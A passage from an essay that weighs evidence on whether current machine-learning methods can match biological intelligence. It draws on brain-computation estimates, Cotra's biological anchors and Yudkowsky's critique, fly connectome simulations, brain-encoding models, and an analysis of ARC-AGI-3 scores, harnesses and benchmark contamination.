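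The functional method takes the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain, where a computer can already do that job, and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and estimated that 10⁹ calculations a second would replace it. That scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, and neural networks that predict its output use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰.

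An estimate based on the visual cortex is much lower. An efficient network takes 10⁹ FLOP to classify a photograph, and people recognize about ten images a second, so matching them would take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, which would put the whole brain at 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. This estimate leaves out a lot, since the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and these networks make mistakes that people don't.

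The limit method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, this is also the maximum number of useful operations a second. The communication method would infer computing power from how much information the brain's parts exchange, but Carlsmith only sketches it.

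Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), he compares making the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a cleverer builder might use fewer. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures. Simulating a whole brain the way David Beniaguev and colleagues modeled a single neuron could take 10²¹ FLOP/s.

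An Nvidia H100, a chip on sale since 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that neural networks use, about the same as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. But storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take at least 100 terabytes, more than a thousand times the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

### A lifetime of computation

Running a mind is much cheaper than training one. A fairer comparison with training is everything that a brain computes while its owner grows up and learns a profession, which takes about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds:

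$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}\times 10^{9}\ \text{s}=10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, or a tenth of the estimated computation a human brain does in a lifetime. Companies now seldom publish the figure, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4.5, from early 2025, more than 10²⁶. If the largest training runs have grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, roughly the rate Epoch measured, they now take about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 200 lifetimes.

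In 2020 it was reasonable to say that neural networks did worse than people because they had done less computing. That explanation no longer works if Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power is right. It would still work if a brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, because a lifetime would then take 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times more than today's largest training runs.

A shortage of arithmetic no longer looks like an obstacle, which supports the claim that current methods are enough. But whatever machines still lack must then have some other cause, such as a worse learning procedure or worse data, which weakens the claim. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts 30 years of brain activity at 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP and predicts that AGI will need about as much training computation as GPT-4. GPT-4 was not an AGI by most definitions, so it must have lacked something besides computation. The essay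 suggests that memory is part of the explanation, because a brain moves about as many bytes as it performs operations, while graphics chips can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to move one byte.

A network that learned a child's whole range of skills within 10²⁴ FLOP would be strong evidence that current methods suffice. We should become less confident that machine learning can reach biological-level intelligence if training runs passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the top of Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computation over a lifetime, and kept growing while the networks' abilities leveled off below the human level.

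### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used numbers like these to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI and how fast the available computation was growing. The forecast date is when the available computation reaches the amount needed.

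For the amount required, Cotra averaged several "anchors" taken from biology. One was the computation in a human lifetime. The highest counted everything that animal nervous systems had computed during evolution, more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Most of the weight went to anchors that imagine a network about as expensive to run as a brain and estimate the cost of training it by

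$$\text{training FLOP}=\text{FLOP/s to run}\times\text{seconds per example}\times\text{number of examples}$$

With made-up round numbers of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 10¹³ examples, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP if each example lasts a second. If the network has to act for a whole day before it gets feedback on its performance, training requires about 10³⁴ FLOP. *Biological Anchors* reports a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

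In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, rejects using the brain's computing power to predict when AGI will arrive. A brain uses 20 watts, he points out, but nobody expects AGI in the year when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. Chips and neurons use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything, and he expects them to use computation just as differently. He argues that researchers know neither how brains use computation nor how the first AGI will, so they can't infer how much the AGI will need from how much a brain uses. The amount needed also falls as people learn more about building AI, and nothing about the brain shows how fast. Yudkowsky adds that if having enough hardware made the rest easy, the supercomputers of Moravec's day should have come closer to matching a spider's vision and agility.

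Carl Shulman replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labor going into AI had grown by only a few, so forecasters should pay most attention to computing power. Paul Christiano compared the effects of better software and better hardware in chess. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With modern hardware, the saving would have been more than a thousandfold. But playing at the standard of 2015 required newer software, because the old programs gained too little from extra computing power.

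Yudkowsky's analogy with watts goes too far, because more computation during training has usually made networks smarter, whereas more electricity does not. He makes a better case that we can't learn from biology how much computation is enough.

In 2026 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's forecast with six years of data. Cotra had been right that progress would come from scaling up computation, and nearly right about spending and the price of chips. The big mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed that efficiency would grow more slowly for transformative AI, at about 30% a year. For the leading models it grew about 200% a year, perhaps because the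 easy improvements on AlexNet's task had already been made when the paper measured progress on it.

Better algorithms and more computing together multiplied "effective" computation by 10.7 a year. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update, had expected 3.6. Suppose that 12 orders of magnitude separated GPT-3 from the goal. The time needed to cover them is then

$$\frac{\ln 10^{12}}{\ln 3.6}\approx 22\ \text{years}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\ln 10^{12}}{\ln 10.7}\approx 12\ \text{years}$$

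Counting from 2020, this gives 2042 or 2032. The full calculation gives similar dates. Davidson's model originally gave 2043, and when John Crox put the measured growth rates into it in 2025, it gave 2030.

The retrospective treats the corrected date as a success for the method because it agrees with what many forecasters now expect. But the data test only how fast effective computation grew, not whether a brain-sized anchor is the right amount of computation, and agreement with current opinion is a poor substitute for that test. Yudkowsky had also expected the forecast to fail because someone would invent a new paradigm. The retrospective finds no such break, and counts the models that reason at length before answering, which appeared in 2024, as a smaller change. Whether they were a new paradigm is partly a matter of definition. Either way, six years of fairly predictable gains from large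 trained networks are more likely if current methods can reach biological-level intelligence than if they cannot, so the gains raise the odds somewhat that they can. A long period in which effective computation grew but abilities did not would lower those odds.

### Whether intelligence needs new hardware

Some critics object to counting operations because they think digital chips are the wrong kind of machine. Kirkpatrick (2025) argues in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* that only a new computing paradigm could produce devices that replicate people, partly because neurons do more complicated things than transistors. They do, but nobody proposes replacing each neuron with one transistor. Carlsmith's range allows each neuron between 100 and 1,000,000 operations a second. Complicated neurons take more computing power to simulate, but their complexity doesn't rule out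 a simulation unless they do something uncomputable, as Penrose proposes.

Kirkpatrick also argues that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside the logic of computers. But when mathematicians prove a statement that can't be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic, they use stronger axioms, and a program can use the same ones.

Efficiency is a more practical worry. *Brain Efficiency* distinguishes several kinds, including energy per operation, size, speed, and how much data a system needs to learn. A chip can use far more energy per operation than a brain and still be faster. A computer that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $20 an hour, which is not much more than many people's wages.

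Better hardware could therefore make machine intelligence cheaper without being necessary for it. Evidence that such hardware is necessary would be a task on which digital networks stopped improving, no matter how much computation and data they got, while a device built on other principles and trained on the same data kept improving.

### Simulating an animal from its wiring

Carlsmith had to guess which details of a nervous system matter. Researchers can test such guesses with a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. They turn the map into a program, give each neuron a simple response to its inputs, and see how much of the animal's behavior the program reproduces.

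The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since the 1980s. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) notes that they still argue about what the worm does and why. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, or whether one excites or inhibits the next. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. In 2024, Mengdi Zhao and colleagues got a simulated worm to wriggle toward food, but only after adjusting the connections until the model's activity resembled recordings from living worms.

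The fruit fly has given better results. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated an adult fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Every neuron followed the same rule:

$$\tau\,\frac{dV}{dt}=-(V-V_{\text{rest}})+I$$

V is the neuron's voltage, I is the input it receives from other neurons, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting level. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, which raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, and then V resets. Shiu and colleagues took synapse counts from the map, used predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others, and tuned one number, the strength per synapse.

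Activating the simulated neurons that taste sugar caused activity to spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which other neurons would trigger feeding, and experiments on living flies supported those predictions. Activating touch neurons in the antennae triggered a circuit that flies use for grooming. The model had no body, did not learn, and, unlike a living brain, was silent until stimulated. Still, very crude neurons were enough to reproduce parts of the fly's behavior once the wiring was right. The argument that a computer could simulate a brain in practice depends on this kind of result, because it assumes that most of the molecular detail can be left out.

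In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used machine learning to estimate the properties of neurons and synapses that the wiring map leaves out. They modeled 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, fixed the wiring to match the map, and trained the network to detect movement in video. Although they never trained it on recordings from neurons, the activity of its cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This is some of the best evidence that training can reproduce biological solutions, although evolution had already produced the wiring and training only had to fill in the details.

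Researchers and hobbyists have since connected such models to bodies. On 3 September 2026 the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*). People soon had it playing Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026) examined the code behind such projects in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a simulated fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had been overtrained on one track and could not play others. The fly also made little use of what it saw.

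One hobby project that closes the loop between sensing and movement shows how much people have to add to the connectome. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons that runs faster than real time on a home graphics card. Its builder wrote software that converts webcam images into signals for the fly's motion-detecting neurons and gyroscope readings into signals for its balance organs, and a rule that converts the activity of its leg neurons into motor speeds for a small walking machine. Design choices in any of these parts could produce behavior that an observer credits to the connectome.

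In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly. The worm's network received signals from the fly's body, and a second, artificial network learned by reinforcement to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the trained network rather than the worm's wiring. Realistic walking was therefore almost as likely with the wrong connectome as with the right one, so its likelihood ratio as evidence for a connectome is close to 1.

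In the sphinx, machine learning produced realistic walking from a nearly irrelevant starting point. This is evidence in favor of current methods, but only modest evidence, because the network was imitating one well-recorded behavior. As Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues acknowledge, we can't learn anything about worms or flies from the sphinx.

The right wiring seems to help. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the fly's connectome as the layout of a network and trained it with reinforcement learning to control a simulated fly. It learned several kinds of movement from less experience than networks with other layouts. Other groups are testing how much behavior the wiring produces by itself. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports some behavior with no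 training at all. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survive when the model drives engineered actuators, but that coordination needs stand-ins.

The important comparison for the current-methods claim is between evolved wiring and wiring that a training procedure finds from scratch. We should believe the claim more if networks trained from random weights matched a fly's whole range of behavior, including how it copes with damage and strange surroundings. We should believe it less if only copied connectomes could do this, or if simulations worked only after researchers added the chemistry inside each cell. The second result would suggest that the simple units in today's networks leave out something important.

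### Predicting brain activity

Neuroscientists can also compare the inside of a trained network with the inside of a living brain. They usually do it with an encoding model. Volunteers watch films or read sentences in a scanner, and the researchers run the same material through a network. At each moment t the network's internal activity is a list of numbers, x, and the scanner records a signal, y, from each small region of the brain. For each region the researchers look for weights w that turn the one into the other:

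$$\min_{w}\;\sum_t\left(y_t-w\cdot x_t\right)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The last term penalizes large weights to keep the model from memorizing the noise. The researchers then test the model on material they did not use for fitting, by correlating its predictions with the recorded signal. Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a brain never responds to the same film in exactly the same way twice. The researchers therefore use repeated viewings to estimate the highest achievable correlation, called the noise ceiling. If the model's correlation is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.5, the model reaches 80% of the achievable correlation but explains only 16% of the variation in the raw signal.

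Some networks predict brain activity surprisingly well even though nobody designed them to resemble brains. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting the brain's responses to sentences. Bernstein Network's *Language models from Artificial Intelligence can predict how the human brain responds* reports a similar result for vision by Adrien Doerig and colleagues. Schrimpf's group also found that untrained networks with random weights predicted some of the brain's activity. Learning can therefore explain only part of a network's success at predicting brain activity, and the rest comes from the fitting and the network's general design.

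More recent models learn directly from brain recordings. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduces Meta's TRIBE v2, which was trained on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people. It predicts brain responses to new films, speech and text several times more accurately than older linear models, including for people it has no recordings from. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* points out that TRIBE v2 is still an encoding model, which takes a stimulus as input and outputs a predicted blood-oxygen signal. Andreas Tolias and colleagues built a "digital twin" of a mouse's visual cortex from brain recordings of mice watching action movies. According to Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, the twin predicts how the neurons will respond to new images.

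Such models can learn from several animals at once, and The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* takes this as a sign that brains share something like an alphabet and a grammar. But a model trained to reproduce brain activity is little evidence about whether machines can be intelligent, because a model can predict what a system does without sharing its abilities. The results of Schrimpf and Doerig are more relevant, because their networks had learned only from text and came to resemble brains though nobody trained them to.

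In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues doubt that the networks closely resemble the brain, and argue that a network can predict the brain's activity well without working in the same way. Suppose a region of the brain responds to the shape of animals, and a network has learned to recognize only fur. The network would still predict the region's activity very well for ordinary photographs, because things shaped like animals are usually furry. A picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant would expose the difference. People mostly call it a cat, while many networks trained on photographs have called it an elephant. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to run experiments that vary one property at a time, and say that networks explain almost none of the findings psychologists have made that way.

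The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte has a similar remedy, which is to provoke disagreement among models, as he explains in Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). In a 2020 study with Tal Golan and Prashant Raju, he generated images that two networks classified differently and asked people what they saw. At most one network could agree with a given person, so each image counted against at least one model. Ordinary test images cannot do this because all good models agree on them.

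Several teams hope these models will keep getting better and are spending tens of millions of dollars to train networks on large amounts of brain data, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Stanford plans to collect data for five years for a digital twin of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. In November, Bing Brunton, who helped make the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also explain how brains work, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

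Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, thinks that researchers must first understand the models. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," Pavlick said in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). Mariya Toneva is more hopeful, and proposes treating networks as biologists treat fruit flies, by altering them and watching what changes (*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, 2026). Even a network that researchers don't understand is easier to experiment on than a brain, because they can record every unit and rerun the network as often as they like.

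The debate is about explaining brains, but a machine could match human abilities without explaining how brains work. Drew Linsley and colleagues found in 2023 that as image classifiers became more accurate, the best of them became worse at predicting activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. This would be evidence against current methods if intelligence required brain-like processing, but performance alone evidently doesn't require it, since the classifiers got better at the task. A mismatch with the brain would count against current methods if it went together with a weakness, for instance if the networks that processed images least like a brain were also the ones that failed when the lighting or background changed. Evidence in favor of current methods would be a network, trained without any brain data, that passed the controlled experiments Bowers asks for and became more brain-like as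 it got better at handling such changes.

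## Controlled tests on unfamiliar problems

Researchers have to test a network on unfamiliar problems to learn how it handles them, because comparing it with a brain doesn't show this. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). The ARC Prize foundation builds them around François Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The first two versions are puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of 135 small computer games.

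### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that people or machines play without being told the rules or the goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to discover what the controls do, guess the goal, and then reach it on a series of levels that combine the earlier lessons in harder ways.

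The designers left out words, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". The games still require some basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, for instance that objects persist and bump into each other. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether a single program could solve two of them while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions. If it could, the games probably had too much in common. They also rejected any level, except the easy opening ones, that random key-presses would win more than once in 10,000 tries.

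ARC Prize then paid members of the public in San Francisco to play the games. The paper puts the number of players at 486, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts it at 458. About ten people tried each game, once only, and a game could enter the benchmark if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard, and doesn't imply that a typical person can. In ARC Prize's released results for the 25 public games, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players solved the easiest game, but only two of 14 solved the hardest.

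A machine's score depends on how many actions it takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine needs a, its score for the level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. If people need 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%. A machine that needed 20 actions would get 25%. Squaring the ratio separates machines that nearly match people from machines that blunder through in the end. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a machine after five times the human number of actions, so in an official run the machine that needed 100 would get nothing.

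Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a machine that completes the first three at human speed and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The total score is the average over all the games. A total of 60% could therefore mean that the machine finished every level with about 29% more actions than the baseline, or that it played some games perfectly and failed the others.

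The baseline for each level was originally the second-best player. ARC Prize changed it to the median player after finding a level where achieving the lowest possible number of actions could depend on one lucky early choice. It also raised the maximum score for a single level from 100% to 115%, so that excellent results on other levels could make up for one poor level. Both changes made the test easier but raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The median covers only players who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the average person's performance. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

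### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of slightly later models, which did no better. Usually a model identified what a control did but couldn't use that to form a plan. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one key rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but never worked out that it had to do both, in that order, to copy a target picture. Both models also misidentified the games as Tetris, Frogger and other well-known games, and wasted moves as a result.

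In July OpenAI found part of the explanation in the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and which tools it may use during a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh on every turn from a list of recent moves and its own short notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output.

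Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing information about its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use.

ARC Prize therefore ran GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. It scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the "provider adapter", which preserves the reasoning and summarizes long records. The adapter run also cost less. News reports often compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the same private games, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Sol had played in the standard harness. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous for two months but doesn't settle whether ability changed abruptly.

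The later models show the same gap between harnesses. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The results page doesn't list a harness for Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, but the score evidently didn't come from the standard one.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
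| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The right column depends on the question. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning gives it a handicap that the human testers never had. The adapter therefore seems the fairer comparison for judging whether current methods can learn a new game. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because that harness treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with only its own notes. That demand is reasonable, although a person with severe amnesia might fail to meet it and still be intelligent.

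Smaller systems have done well too. The ARC Prize competition of 2026 required entries to run offline on modest hardware, and the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an open model on one graphics card for nine hours. The model's weights were not trained on the test games. Each agent tested guesses with short bursts of moves, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files it could read later. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design and training choices. Because people built the system for this benchmark, its score partly reflects their ingenuity, but it does show that the games don't require a giant company's best model.

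### What the scores measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well a system learns in an unfamiliar situation, but its scores could be too low or too high for reasons that have little to do with learning.

The harness affects the scores, and perception may too, since human players see a colored picture while the models receive the same screen as 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the scores depend on perception, not planning. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* rejects this because a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game without changing how the screens were presented. The model could therefore read those screens well enough. But it scored 0% on another game with or without the Duke harness, and that failure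 could have come from perception, reasoning or both.

A machine can also pass a level without understanding it. In one recording, Opus 4.7 happened to complete an opening level in 37 actions despite reasoning from the mistaken idea that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from the mistake. This is a good reason to give later levels more weight, and it makes luck a poor explanation for scores near 100%.

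The ARC-AGI-3 games seem to measure something that the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles miss. On ARC Prize's results page, a model called Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on the puzzles but 2.55% on the games, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scores 57.5% and 0.42%. The harness may account for some of the gap. The puzzles also need less general knowledge than many people supposed. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The previous year's competition winner scored 24%, though on a different set of puzzles.

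With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had incorrectly predicted that the number of actions would still separate humans from AI, and that even a machine that solved a game would need much more exploration than a person. ARC Prize now finds that brute-force programs still waste moves, but that a leading model plays about as efficiently as people do once it has understood a game.

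I would call that the most informative result on taste alone, but there is a better reason to value it.

The organizers made their prediction in advance and had built the benchmark to show the gap, so they had no motive to underestimate the machines' rivals. The prediction's failure should shift the views of anyone who shared it.

But the score counts only actions, so it doesn't reflect thinking time or money. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 private games, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The score also doesn't reflect how much training a system had. A high score shows that a trained model can learn a new game from very few moves, but not that it gained that ability from a human amount of experience.

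ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as an AGI, and had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was one. The games have a narrow format, their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal, whereas life is messier and people often have to choose their own goals. These are sound reasons to limit what we conclude from the result, but they don't suggest that Astra failed to learn the games.

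### Contamination and Goodhart's law

A benchmark can also lose its validity over time, for example through contamination, when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs it had helped select, after its audit found that leading models could reproduce some of the original programmers' fixes from memory. Many of the automatic checks also rejected fixes that worked. Contamination inflates scores and faulty checks lower them, and a score alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

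Keeping the questions secret prevents the crudest kind of contamination, but a developer can still train a model on similar questions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, the secret set contains hardly any kind of puzzle the model hasn't seen. The organizers believe that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Their evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use that color code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

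This is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. Test scores are useful because more able systems usually score higher, provided nobody has tuned the systems for the test. Once a score brings publicity and customers, developers look for the easiest way to raise it, which may improve nothing else. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* attributes AI systems' success on the ARC puzzles to the laboratories' tuning. One example is the company Poetiq's solver, which has a language model write, run and correct a program for each puzzle. Poetiq replied that the solver is specialized but the system behind it is general.

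Some of the progress is real despite optimization. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, which must have helped. But o3 was also one of the first models to reason at length before answering, and such models soon became much better at mathematics and programming. The best way to tell a real improvement from a tuned one is to look for gains on tasks that nobody was targeting.

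ARC Prize designed the ARC-AGI-3 games with this history in mind. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and rely on different mechanics. The foundation refuses to list scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. It also released a harness that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves, to show how little such a score can mean.

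The public games are still useful for finding out what a model can do with help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and plan moves with it. Two Claude models together reached about 99%, when the best verified score on the private games was 7.78%. Part of the 99% comes from a generous rule that let a second model replay any game that scored under 80 and counted the better result. Even so, the researchers never changed the models' weights, so the models apparently had much of the ability before the standard harness could detect it.

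It is unclear how much of Astra's result is due to contamination. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, ARC Prize has to send the games to those servers, where they could leak. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on large numbers of similar games. The offline competition avoids leaks by using a separate set of 55 games, though its entrants tuned their systems for the benchmark. Leaks therefore cannot explain the 72.56% score in that competition, and tuning for this one format is a less plausible explanation for the scores of models that people use mainly for other work. Still, Astra's score is weaker evidence of general learning if OpenAI trained it heavily on similar games.

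### Replacing a test that machines have passed

ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says it hopes to launch in early 2027. To an impatient observer, it looks as if the examiners change their definition of intelligence after machines pass a test of it.

The foundation's own, more flattering account, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), describes each version as a response to weaknesses revealed by progress on the previous one. For example, ARC-AGI-3 added exploration, which static puzzles did not test. Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed the same throughout, since 2019. If a test was a stand-in for something broader, its designers can reasonably replace it when it no longer distinguishes between systems, as doctors replace a blood test that misses too many cases.

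Replacing the test is fair. Treating the old result as though it had never happened is not. When it released its human data, ARC Prize wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If the machines' failure was evidence against human-like learning, then their success must be evidence for it. This follows from the rules of probability. For any claim H,

$$P(H)=P(\text{pass})\,P(H\mid\text{pass})+P(\text{fail})\,P(H\mid\text{fail})$$

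Suppose a skeptic in March gave a 30% probability to the claim that current methods can learn new tasks as people do. The skeptic thought a pass that year had a 10% chance, and would have dropped to 25% after a failure. If x is the skeptic's probability after a pass, then 0.30 = 0.1x + 0.9 × 0.25, so x is 75%. Someone who confidently expects a failure, and would lower their probability only slightly after one, must raise it a lot after a pass.

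Models' low scores on each new version of the benchmark deserve less weight than they usually get. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the benchmarks as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and designers who look for such tasks will find ones that today's models fail. Those failures prove that gaps exist, but they are little evidence of how common the gaps are. How hard the designers had to look would be more informative. When o3 appeared, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived once people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

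ARC-AGI-4 is supposed to test invention, the creation of new ideas rather than the application of known ones. If members of the public can pass it on their first visit, it will be another refinement of the same human-level measure. If only unusually inventive people can pass it, ARC Prize will have raised the standard from human-level to exceptional, and a machine's failure will no longer show that it lacks abilities ordinary people have.

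### The argument that performance is already enough

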